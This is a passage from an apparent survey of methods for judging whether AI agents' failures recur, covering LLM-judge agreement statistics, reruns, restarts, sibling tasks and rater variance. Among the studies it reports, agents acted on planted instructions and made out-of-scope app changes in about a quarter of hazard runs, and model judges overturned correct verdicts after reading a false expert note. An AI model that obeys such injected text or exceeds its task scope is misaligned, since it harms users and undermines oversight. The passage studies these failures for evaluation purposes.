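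HORIZON needs a different explanation because its human labels came from one annotator and had not been settled. Its model judge had a kappa of 0.84 with those labels, well above the 0.61 between the two experts. In the simple yes-or-no example, the kappa between two raters with independent errors equals the product of their kappas with the correct labels, so the annotator would need a kappa of at least 0.84 with the correct labels. If this annotator was one of the two experts, the other's kappa could be no higher than about 0.73. The judge and this annotator may also have shared a particular reading of the categories, in which case the 0.84 measures how well the judge reproduces one person's habits.

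Dropping disputed cases has much the same effect as settling them. Huang and colleagues tested an automatic rule that decides whether an agent has avoided repeating an earlier failure. A human and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 180 cases, and the researchers kept only the 132 on which they agreed. The rule was right in 81.8% of these. If it were right in only half of the 48 disputed cases, its accuracy across all 180 would be 73%.

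### Choosing the commonest label

A judge can reach high raw agreement largely by giving the most common answer. MAST's judge gave the same yes-or-no answer as the annotators 89% of the time without worked examples in its prompt, and 94% of the time with them. The published precision and recall imply that only about 16% of the annotators' answers were "yes". A judge that always answered "no" would therefore have agreed with them about 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0. The kappas for MAST's judge, 0.58 without examples and 0.77 with them, show more clearly how much the examples helped.

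These figures are also based on very few failures. The published rates are consistent with a test in which the annotators marked about 13 failures and the judge found eight of those without examples and ten with examples. Much of the improvement comes from finding two more failures.

When a failure is frequent, a judge who knows nothing about a conversation is most likely to be right by answering "yes". *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used MAST to compare conversations between agents before and after training, and its judge marked a specification or system-design failure in about 88% of conversations both times. Two judges who each said "yes" to a random 88% of conversations would agree on about 79% of them.

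That study kept MAST's definitions and prompt but replaced o1 with GPT-5 mini. The kappa of 0.77 does not apply to its labels, because it was measured with a different judge on different transcripts. After training, coordination failures fell from 67.8% of conversations to 62.0%, and verification failures from 58.8% to 53.5%. A judge can still detect a real change if it is equally strict with conversations from before and after training. But if training also changed how the agents write, the new style might affect the judge's labels, and differences of five or six points are small enough for this to matter.

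### Agreement between models that share errors

Models with the same instructions don't always agree. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional judge models the same final answers from multi-agent systems, with the correct answers and definitions of the failure types. The judges disagreed on the detailed causes. This is unsurprising, since about three quarters of the failures were answers that looked plausible and came with no error message, and a wrong final answer can often be explained by several causes.

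Close agreement between models does not necessarily mean their answers are correct. Suppose two judges are each right about 80% of transcripts on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of transcripts, and 94% of the answers they agree on are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every transcript, but only 80% of those answers are correct, and the second judge adds no information.

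Models can make the same errors because they learned from similar text, descend from the same base model, or received the same misleading instructions. In *BenchTrace*, both annotator models received the same draft, and the human expert's task was to resolve conflicts between them. If both models accepted a wrong label from the draft, there was no conflict to resolve. People can agree on wrong answers too, as the three instructor pilots who learned HFACS sometimes did.

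Repeated answers from one model are even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek three times on each item at a temperature of zero and took the majority label. Like voting among an agent's answers, this can remove occasional errors but not consistent ones, such as misreading a definition.

A person can measure how often the models agree on a wrong label by labeling a random sample of all items without seeing the models' answers. Reviewing only the items on which the models disagree leaves that rate unknown.

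### Labels that choose a useful repair

A label can be useful even if nobody has measured whether people agree on it. Sentry stores a short lesson after each successful recovery, with the broad type of failure and more specific labels such as "repetition or looping" or "over-exploration". When it detects another failure, it retrieves lessons with matching labels. Ji and colleagues varied how it chose these lessons on tasks that it had not used to build its initial collection:

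| How Sentry chose lessons | WebShop (average reward) | Mind2Web Replay (share of steps completed) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Same broad type of failure | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Same broad type and at least one specific label in common | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The specific labels improved results on both benchmarks, which suggests that they contain information about which repair will work. Measuring agreement between raters would not have shown this. However, the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned the labels both when storing lessons and when retrieving them, so the labels only had to be consistent with each other. An engineer who labelled the failures by hand might retrieve different lessons.

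The labels also did not show that an agent would stay stuck without help. Ji and colleagues took 200 points at which Sentry was about to offer advice and continued each run twice from the same state, once with the advice and once without it. By Sentry's own check, the agent recovered within ten steps in 60.5% of the runs with advice and 33.5% of the runs without it.

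## Testing whether an error comes back

A label for a failure does not reveal whether the agent would fail in the same way again. To find out, an evaluator has to run the agent more than once, and can do so in three ways:

| Test | Held fixed | Free to vary | What a recurrence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the task | The agent, the task and its starting state | Everything the agent does | The agent tends to make this error on this task |
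| Restart just before the error | All of the above, plus every step up to that point | What the agent does next | The agent tends to make this error once it has reached this state |
| Run sibling tasks | The agent and the suspected trigger | Subject, data, tools, names, output format | The agent tends to make this error on other tasks with the same trigger |

A rerun is the simplest test, but it cannot distinguish a fault in the agent from a peculiarity of the task. A restart shows whether the error depends on earlier events in the run. Only sibling tasks give evidence about work the agent has not yet attempted, so they are the best basis for changing the agent. In all three tests, the evaluator has to look for the same error, not just any failure.

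### Rerunning the same task

Many benchmarks report how often an agent solves a task in all three of its attempts. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents did not do this for any of the 18 tasks in one tier, and the paper concludes that the failures recur. That result alone is weak evidence of recurrence, because an agent with a one-in-three chance of solving each task on each attempt would still have about an even chance of getting the same result. The number of tasks solved at least once is more informative. It was also zero for two of the agents, GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, so each failed all 54 attempts. GLM-5.3-Flash's failures may not have been much alike, though, because its best and worst scores on a task differed by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 5.

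*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives an explicit rule for calling a failure systematic. It tested agents on back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. When an agent failed a task, the researchers had it try the task twice more, and they called the failure systematic if at least two of the three attempts failed. Of 124 failures, 78 met this rule. The rule is lenient because only one of the two repeat attempts has to fail. An agent that fails a task half the time would meet it after 75% of its initial failures.

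They therefore added a stricter check. They restored each of the 78 runs to the point just before an irreversible action, usually a refund or an email, then repeated that action and let the agent continue. They did this five times per run. In 62 cases, half of the original 124, the agent succeeded at most once. They later looked for failures by a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and only three of 210 first attempts met the two-out-of-three rule. When they replayed those three, the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of the continuations, so the original failures were probably bad luck.

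A rerun can also test whether a single error within a run comes back. *AeroCopilotBench* reviewed 557 failed runs by four models in a simulated cockpit. It labelled 54.4% of them "inconsistent execution", which usually meant that the model skipped, for no visible reason, a step it had carried out in another run of the same scenario. In 39.1%, the model gave a reason for departing from the aircraft's handbook. For example, one model left a standby battery off because it believed the electrical fire procedure required this.

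The errors with a stated reason look more systematic. The least successful of the four models had 526 failed items without a stated reason, and the most successful had 114. The number of failed items with a stated reason varied much less, from 117 to 164. Some of the reasons recurred in at least three models, mostly in four scenarios where general aviation knowledge conflicts with the handbook. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of all the models tested, succeeded in 40% of its runs in those scenarios, but in 80% on comparison tasks that were about as hard for weak models. These results fit the idea that slips are random and mistakes are systematic. The fit is partly built into the method, because the researchers identified inconsistent execution by comparing runs.

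### Restarting just before the error

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used restarts to find where a coding agent goes wrong. They ran an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 software repair tasks, and selected failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved in two to six of the eight runs. For each selected run, they started a fresh copy of the environment, repeated the recorded commands and checked that the outputs matched. They then gave the agent its own transcript up to a chosen step and let it continue with new random sampling and the steps left in its 100-step limit. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that step.

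In one run, the agent was fixing a layout bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Nine of 32 continuations from just before step 6 succeeded, but none of the 32 from just after it did. Step 6 was a harmless file search, but by then the agent had misidentified the part of the code that contained the bug. Three judge models that read the transcript placed the first mistake at step 17, where the agent wrote out its wrong diagnosis in full, and a fourth placed it at step 49, a test run that passed.

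The study covers 47 failed runs and 15,576 continuations. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss in the chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps, so an evaluator may have no single error to test for recurrence. Labels based on reading the transcript were a poor guide to where these losses occurred. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the steps that the judge models had labelled as the first mistake, and at 64 of them (67%) the success rate did not drop.

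A drop shows that a step mattered, but not that the agent would take it again. To find out, someone would have to read the continuations from just before the step and count how many repeat the error. In the Matplotlib run, nine of the 32 continuations succeeded, and these presumably avoided the wrong diagnosis, since the agent almost never recovered from it. The agent therefore repeated the error in at most about 23 continuations, and some of those may have failed for other reasons.

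Restarts also take a lot of compute, with each failed run needing 331 continuations on average. About a quarter of the runs could not be replayed exactly because commands had printed random values. In 31% of the continuations the agent ran out of steps, so part of a late drop may come from having fewer steps left rather than from an error.

Canale and Soulis used restarts to test repairs. They restored a failed run, replaced one action with another proposed by a diagnosing model, and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted its success rate. The best of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo. Without the placebo, even a worthless diagnosis would have seemed useful, because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the researchers repeated the agent's original action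 at a random step.

That 27.7% comes from the same 62 failures in which only 3.5% of continuations succeeded in the earlier check. Part of the gap is due to selection, since the researchers kept only runs with few successes at that earlier point. The success rate also seems to vary with the step from which a run is continued. In one example, the placebo succeeded in none of five continuations from step 34 and in three of five from step 42, although five is a small sample. Anyone claiming that a failure recurs after a restart should therefore specify the step from which the run was restarted.

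### Building sibling tasks

A restart tests an error within a single task. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, instead test whether it returns in new ones. Their software works in five steps:

1. **Explain the failure.** A language model reads the failed run and records the wrong or missing action, the point where it occurred, the condition that triggered it and a correction. For example, an agent calculates a total but stops without saving the report that the task requires.
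2. **Build siblings.** The software writes new tasks that keep the trigger and change the subject, data, tools, names or output format. The analysis of a data file might become a database query whose result the agent must also save.
3. **Validate them.** A reference solution must pass the new task's checks, and doing nothing must fail them. The software then inspects the code of the checks, and a separate model session looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.
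4. **Judge recurrence.** The same agent attempts each sibling up to three times, and a language model decides whether the original error came back. Stopping without saving counts, but a wrong total or a failed attempt to save does not.
5. **Apply the thresholds.** A sibling counts as a recurrence if the error appears in at least one attempt. The verdict depends on how many siblings count.

Huang and colleagues ran 22 combinations of models and agent software on tasks derived from ten benchmarks. They obtained 239 explanations and tested 119 of them on siblings before the budget ran out:

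| Verdict | Rule | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | At least three siblings, with a recurrence in two thirds or more | 20 |
| Weak | At least three siblings, with a recurrence in some but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Task-specific | At least three siblings, with no recurrence | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than three siblings | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and about a fifth met the criterion for agent behaviour. A plausible explanation of one failed transcript is therefore weak evidence that the agent will repeat the error elsewhere. *DeepEdu-F* reported that 81% of errors recurred, a larger share than in these tests, but it used different agents and tasks and compared only descriptions of the failures.

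In 1,451 rounds of building, the test with the reference solution and the idle agent rejected 349 candidate tasks, and the reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common defect was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In a manual audit of 20 finished environments, six still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. When a task has such a fault, the explanation may attribute an error in the test to the agent.

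Huang and colleagues also compared their detailed descriptions with eight fixed categories on the same 961 failures. The category "incomplete" contained 264 failures, which the software divided among 163 finer groups. For example, some agents planned an action but never carried it out, while others kept researching until the run ended and never created the file. These failures would need different repairs.

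The number 163 is not a count of distinct errors. It works out to fewer than two failures per group, and the 961 failures formed between 23 and 665 groups, depending on the grouping rule. Most groups also had no evidence of recurrence. In the full collection of 1,244 failures, only 161 of 565 groups were linked to a sibling test, and 33 of those received the verdict "agent behaviour".

Two annotators checked the descriptions of 30 failures. For each failure, they judged the description the software had assigned and a similar one from another group, without knowing which was which. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit the failures, but it does not show that the verdicts on recurrence are right, because the annotators did not judge whether an error had come back in a sibling task.

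### How much the thresholds let through

The threshold of two thirds sounds strict, but a sibling needs only one recurrence in up to three attempts. Let q be the chance that the agent makes the error in a single attempt. The chance that it does so at least once in three attempts is

s = 1 − (1 − q)³

With three siblings, at least two must show the error. The chance of that is

P = 3s²(1 − s) + s³

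For an error with a 40% chance per attempt, s is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, and P is 0.88. For one with a 10% chance, s is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and P is 0.18. The chance of no recurrence in any of the nine attempts is (1 − q)⁹, and the remaining cases are weak:

| Chance of the error per attempt | Agent behaviour | Weak | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 20% | 48% | 38% | 13% |
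| 40% | 88% | 11% | 1% |

An error that the agent makes in one attempt out of five thus has nearly an even chance of being classed as agent behaviour. That verdict is a reason to investigate the error, but it doesn't mean the agent usually makes it. An error that the agent makes in 10% of attempts can receive any of the three verdicts by chance.

The calculation assumes that the error is equally likely to recur in every sibling and that all attempts are independent. Neither is likely to be exactly true. Attempts at one sibling tend to give the same result because they share the same wording and data. If they always did, the second and third attempts would add nothing, and the chance of meeting the criterion would fall from 88% to 35% for the more frequent error and from 18% to 3% for the less frequent one. Evaluators could avoid some of this uncertainty by reporting the number of recurrences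 in each sibling. Nine attempts are still few, however. Even if the error never recurred in nine independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate would be about 28%.

The rule also lacks a comparison with tasks that do not contain the trigger. If an agent fails to save its work in 40% of all tasks, whether or not the trigger is present, the error would usually meet the criterion. The explanation would then appear confirmed even if the proposed trigger were irrelevant. Meeting the criterion is therefore better evidence that the error recurs across tasks than of what causes it.

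### When the error does not come back

If an error recurs in no sibling, it may have been random, but the explanation may also have been wrong. In the juggling error, a model took 2/7 of 84 to be 12. Suppose somebody attributes this to a general difficulty with fractions. Siblings that ask for 3/5 of some apples or 1/4 of some coins would probably not reproduce the error, so the verdict would be "task-specific", even though the model repeatedly makes such errors on prompts that contain 2/7. An explanation can also be correct but incomplete, if the error needs two conditions and the siblings keep only one.

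Rerunning the original task helps distinguish these cases. If the error keeps returning there but never in the siblings, the explanation probably leaves out something about the original task. If it returns in neither, it is more likely to be rare or due to chance. ProbeAgent's verdict depends only on the siblings, so the 48 explanations without a recurrence are not necessarily random errors.

### Adding one hazard at a time

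The missing comparison with trigger-free tasks is central to another study. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, and built several versions of each. One version was clean, and others added a single hazard. The instruction and the correct result were the same in every version. There were four hazards:

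- A person other than the user asks for a change to the task.
- A record contains an instruction to do something unrelated.
- A text asks for a change in an app that the task does not require the agent to modify.
- An error message leaves it unclear whether an action took effect.

Across 16 models, agents tried to make changes in an app outside the task in an average of 0.5% of runs without a hazard. The rate rose to 24.5% when a text contained a request for such a change. It stayed at 0.5% with the request from another person and the unrelated instruction, and rose to 0.9% with the unclear error message. This is strong evidence that a particular condition provokes the error and that a more troublesome environment alone does not. Some of the paper's other contrasts are less informative. For example, an agent cannot follow a planted instruction in the clean version because that version contains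 none.

The hazard resembles a performance-shaping factor in human reliability analysis, since it made the error about 49 times as likely without making it certain. Agents still avoided the error in about three quarters of the runs, though in some cases they may never have seen the text asking for the outside change. When all four hazards were present, agents read that text in 64.7% of runs. They attempted such a change in 18.0% of all these runs, and in 23.9% of those where they had read the text. A sibling test also needs to check whether the agent encountered the trigger, because an agent that never did gives no evidence about how it would respond.

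Retrying rarely made up for the hazards. Thirteen models attempted each task four times. With all the hazards present, 12 of them solved a smaller share of tasks at least once in four attempts than they solved in a single attempt at the clean version. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of tasks at least once in four attempts with the hazards, and 93% in one attempt without them.

Testing one condition at a time can miss errors that occur only when several conditions combine. Of the failures flagged with all the hazards present, 18.9% had not occurred in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Lia and Dipta treat this as an upper limit, and some of those failures may have been absent from the single-hazard runs by chance. Small differences in a condition can also matter. The unrelated instruction made agents fail 3.6% of the tasks they could otherwise solve when it arrived in an email, but 24.3% when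 it arrived in a text message, so "a hidden instruction" would be too vague a description of the trigger.

### Failures at the same stage

Conditions within a task can also influence where agents fail. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight coding agents that control simulated robots, and divided 427 tasks into stages. To put a tomato into a closed fridge, for example, the robot must open the fridge, put the tomato inside and close the fridge. Language models labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. The researchers then compared different agents' failed attempts at the same task.

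When the robots had only their sensors to rely on, pairs of agents failed at the same stage 61% of the time on average. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because the first stage was the most common place to fail in about two thirds of the tasks. Wang and colleagues calculated a baseline of 37% by drawing failure stages at random, using how early or late agents had failed in the other tasks. Among the three strongest agents, which less often failed before reaching any stage, pairs failed at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with a baseline of 31%.

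Each task's most common failure stage also tended to stay the same when agents had full access to the simulator and could restart freely. The researchers excluded tasks where agents most often failed at the first stage under both sets of conditions. In the remaining 83 tasks, the most common failure stage matched in 47 (57%), compared with 9% by chance. Something about the tasks therefore makes certain stages difficult for many agents.

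Agents can fail at the same stage of a task by making different errors. In one task, a robot had to catch a ball in a cup twice. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch and missed the second, but they missed it in different ways. Each agent attempted each task only once under each set of conditions, so we cannot tell from the study whether any of them would fail at the same stage again. Wang and colleagues plan to run each test several times to separate the failures that an agent repeats from those that happen in only one run.

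## Separating rater disagreement from agent variation

An evaluator checks whether an agent repeats an error by comparing the labels of several failed runs. Each label depends on both what the agent did and how the rater read the transcript. Repeated failures can look random if raters label the same error differently, and random failures can look systematic if a rater gives different errors the same label. The evaluator can distinguish these rating effects from the agent's behaviour only if the study varies the runs and the raters separately.

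### How rater errors hide repetition

In this invented example, a scheme has five equally common categories. Each rater chooses the right category 80% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time. An agent fails the same task in two runs, and a different rater labels each transcript.

If the agent made the same kind of error both times, the labels match when both raters are right or when both choose the same wrong category:

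0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65

A failure that always repeats therefore appears to repeat in only 65% of pairs. Perfect raters would also find a 65% match rate for an agent that repeats its error in 65% of pairs, so the match rate alone cannot separate rater disagreement from agent variation. With 20% agreement expected by chance, kappa between two raters of the same transcripts would be (0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.56, slightly below the 0.61 between HORIZON's two experts.

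Labels can also match when the agent made two different errors. One rater may be right while the other wrongly chooses the same category, which can happen in two ways, or both may wrongly choose one of the other three:

2 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.05² = 0.0875

Let r be the share of pairs in which the agent really made the same kind of error. The observed match rate is then 0.65r + 0.0875(1 − r), which gives

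r = (observed match rate − 0.0875) / (0.65 − 0.0875)

Correcting an observed match rate of 50% gives about 73%. The correction has the same form as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses to estimate how common something is from an imperfect yes-or-no test.

In this example, rater errors multiply the gap between the match rate and the 20% chance level by kappa. The evaluator can therefore calculate r without knowing how often the raters are right, as 0.20 + (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.5625, which again gives 73%.

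The correction assumes that every failure has one true category, that the categories are equally common, and that raters err independently, at the same rate in every category, and with each wrong category equally likely. The result is also sensitive to the raters' accuracy. An observed match rate of 50% would correct to 59% if they were right 90% of the time, and to 97% if they were right 70% of the time. The correction also widens the margin of sampling error, from 10 percentage points in the observed match rate to about 18 in the corrected one.

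The least realistic of these assumptions is that errors are evenly spread. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) had two model judges label 600 outputs. The judges agreed on 80.6% of the outputs in one failure category, "shortcut collapse", but on only 7.7% in "overcounting" and none in "confidence snowballing". Two humans using the scheme, however, had reached a kappa of 0.906. If an agent overcounted in every run, two such judges would rarely give matching labels, and a correction based on their average accuracy would not fix this.

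*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled. If the judge classifies failures by type, the sample needs enough examples of each type that matters. Even then, some errors can't be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge flagged no failures, so there were no flagged cases to reweight.

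### How a rater's habit imitates repetition

Suppose the agent's errors fall at random into five equally likely categories, so two runs have the same kind of error 20% of the time. One rater labels every transcript and calls three of the five categories "wrong plan". That label then covers 60% of failures and two others cover 20% each, so the labels of two runs match in 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of pairs. The correction above would raise this figure to 63%, even further from the true 20%. A second rater who merged the same three categories would agree with the first on every transcript, so kappa would be 1.

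A model judge's instructions can give it such a habit. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for evidence of several kinds of failure in maths solutions by twelve models. A classifier then tested the categories in a fixed order and kept the first that fitted. The first category in that order was "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. It was the most common label for all twelve models.

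However, 50.1% of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category. When Beesetty tested for "reasoning drift" first, it became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across the six possible test orders, the share of failures labeled collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. If someone used this classifier to compare repeated runs, many labels would match because of the order of the tests.

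Native speakers of the eleven languages in the study then judged whether collapse had occurred. On 121 solutions, two independent sets of speakers had a kappa of 0.659 with each other, but neither set's kappa with the model judge exceeded 0.094. The category was usable, and the judge's prompt caused most of its disagreement with the speakers. When Beesetty gave the same model the speakers' instructions, its kappa with the second set rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

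Part of the disagreement came from the test. The judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did, but only 1.17 times as often once Beesetty excluded one pair of problems. Two translations of that pair lacked a clause needed to reach the reference answer. Models that solved the problem as written repeatedly received the same failure label because the task was faulty.

Adding more model judges gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By the formula for correlated observations used earlier for steps within a run, ten such judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56,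 so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Close agreement between an LLM judge and people does not fully prevent false findings either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often uncorrected judge scores lead to false findings of a difference. On rating-scale data, the risk stayed high at an agreement of 0.90 and fell to its intended level only above 0.99. A small, consistent bias in the judge's scores barely lowers agreement on individual items, but it does not average out over many items.

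### Task, run and rater

Variance components divide the variation in a set of scores by source. Task variance comes from some tasks being harder than others for the agent, run variance from the agent performing differently when it repeats a task, and rater variance from some raters being stricter than others. The remainder includes noise and combinations of these sources, such as one rater being strict about one kind of task. The same analysis works for failure labels if each label becomes a yes-or-no score, such as 1 for "wrong plan" and 0 for anything else.

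The split shows what more data can fix. With n tasks, m runs per task and K raters who each score every run, the variance of the overall average is roughly

task / n + run / (n × m) + rater / K + remainder / (n × m × K)

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain that more runs reduce the run term but not the task term, because running the same tasks again gives no information about other tasks. The rater term shrinks only with more raters.

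In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) estimated all four components using five models as judges to score answers to 80 questions. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance between questions was 0.634 and the variance between judges was 0.339. Averaging over 80 questions cuts the question variance to 0.008, but the judge variance remains 0.339 because a single judge's leniency or strictness affects every question. With one answer per question and one judge, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score for every model. They propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share, which cancels the judges' average differences without extra scoring but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

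*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses a safety test in which the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items. A consistently strict judge needs recalibrating or replacing, while disagreement about particular items is a reason to reread them. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A far larger design with eight repeated calls cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost, so repeating calls to the same judge is a poor substitute for adding judges.

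Human raters also differ. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on an overall index. They agreed closely about whether the video had frozen and disagreed most about delays, which required them to decide how long a pause was too long. The stricter reviewer joined partway through, and the raw scores showed almost no trend over five months. After adjusting for the reviewers, which was possible only because both had scored the same batches, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. Zhang and Esposito advise treating each new version of a model judge as a new rater.

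The simplest way to separate agent variation from judge variation is to repeat one while keeping the other fixed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports three full reruns, in which the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When fixed transcripts were judged three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. Since each rerun also needed a new judgment, much of the variation between reruns may have come from the judge. Three repeats are too few to say how much, and the two GPT-5.4 figures come from different settings.

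An evaluator can subtract the variance that comes from the judge. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) does this for methods that automatically improve agents. It evaluates the product of each run 8 or 16 times, then subtracts the evaluation noise from the variance between runs. For 9 of 117 configurations the result was negative, meaning that the runs differed no more than they would from noise alone, and the paper reports these results as zero. With failure labels, a result near zero would mean that rater disagreement could explain all the apparent differences between runs.

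Factors other than the agent can also cause run variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, rate limits and timeouts among them. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that existing leaderboards rarely repeat the same task with the same model and software, so run variance can seldom be calculated from them.

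### A design that varies runs and raters

The evaluator starts by running each task several times. Five runs are a workable minimum, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* uses that number. The paper also removes software failures before measuring anything. Signs of these failures include exhausted credit, a dead test environment or a run without tool calls.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that an agent may complete a run without making a genuine attempt, for example by running the wrong specialist model. A few such runs can dominate the variance, so the paper first counts how often an agent makes a genuine attempt and then measures variation among those attempts. Unlike crashes, runs without a genuine attempt are agent failures and should stay in the study under their own label.

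Next, before the transcripts are coded, someone has to locate the origin of the error in each one, using a single written rule. When Shen and colleagues asked three judge models from different families to find the first mistake in each of 57 transcripts, all of them chose the same step in only 3. Two closely related GPT-6 judges chose the same step in 52, but agreement between such similar models is weak evidence that the step is correct.

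At least two raters then label every transcript independently. If there are too many transcripts for two people to read, the evaluator can rotate a larger group, as long as every rater shares some transcripts with others and nobody labels all the runs of a task alone. To measure repetition, the evaluator compares one rater's label for one run with a different rater's label for another run. In the example of the rater who overuses "wrong plan", comparing that rater's labels with an accurate colleague's lowers the match rate from 44% to the correct 20%. This removes the effect of one rater's habit, but not of a habit that both raters share.

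The raters should not know how anyone labelled the other runs. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the transcript and reached a verdict. The judges could run code and inspect the agent's files, yet the note overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also marked more error categories as present when a note asserted that they were, but the effect was much smaller when the note only asked it to check. A label from an earlier run is a similar assertion, so it could sway raters in the same way.

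Hiding too much information from raters can prevent them from using some categories. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) removed the automatic labels and several technical flags from 150 failed episodes before three models relabelled them. The definitions of two of the seven categories depended on those flags, so no model chose those categories, although they accounted for 45 of the automatic labels. Raters need all the evidence that the definitions refer to, but not the conclusions that others drew from it.

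Evaluators can compare some errors without a rater. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow a path through an image and list eight colours in order. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for coincidence to explain this. Evaluators can compare an agent's wrong file paths, amounts or recipients in the same way.

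If a label would lead to a repair that takes a lot of work, evaluators need to test whether the failure recurs on similar tasks, both with and without the suspected trigger.

### Lamp stands in Cairo

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) combined several of these steps. GPT-6.1 Sol directed two human workers in Cairo over chat, aiming to build as many USB desk lamps as possible, and the run produced two. Ahmed and Khalil then used the records to build a simulation with five versions of the city that differ in stock and prices. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each attempted every version three times without hints.

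Two models then labelled the 30 attempts for four failures from the real project, without seeing the names of the attempts. They agreed on 107 of 120 labels, for a kappa of 0.78, but both marked more failures than the researchers had. The choice of rater changed one of the findings. Sol's most common failure was buying too few lamp stands or improvising them according to the researchers (9 of 15 attempts), but giving up too soon on a scarce part according to both models (14 of 15). Both models worked from the same written audits, so their agreement doesn't show whether those audits were accurate.

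Sol tended to repeat the same failure across attempts at the same version of the city. It had the lamp heads wired too late in all three attempts at one version, stopped looking for lights in all three at another, and improvised stands in all three at a third. Improvised stands also caused 14 of its 16 audited attempts to fail in an earlier simulator with different code, so this failure is less likely to be an accident of one simulator. But part of the repetition was built in, because the simulation made stands scarce to match their scarcity in Cairo. For Opus, differences between attempts at the same version accounted for 88% of the variance in the number of lamps, so a single attempt at each version would have measured it poorly.

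### Sixteen invented failures

A small hypothetical dataset shows how the analysis works. An office agent attempts four tasks six times each. Of the 24 runs, three end in a software crash and five succeed, which leaves 16 failures, four per task. Two raters label each failure as an invented fact, a misread result, a skipped step, a wrong plan or a faulty tool call.

| Task | Rater A | Rater B | Same run, A and B match | Different runs, both A | Different runs, both B | Different runs, A and B |
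|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | Invented in all four | Invented in three, misread in one | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 9 of 12 |
| Migration | Misread, skipped, tool call, plan | The same as A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Refund | Plan in all four | Skipped in all four | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Scheduling | Plan in all four | Misread, plan, skipped, invented | 1 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 12 |
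| Total | | | 8 of 16 | 18 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 12 of 48 |

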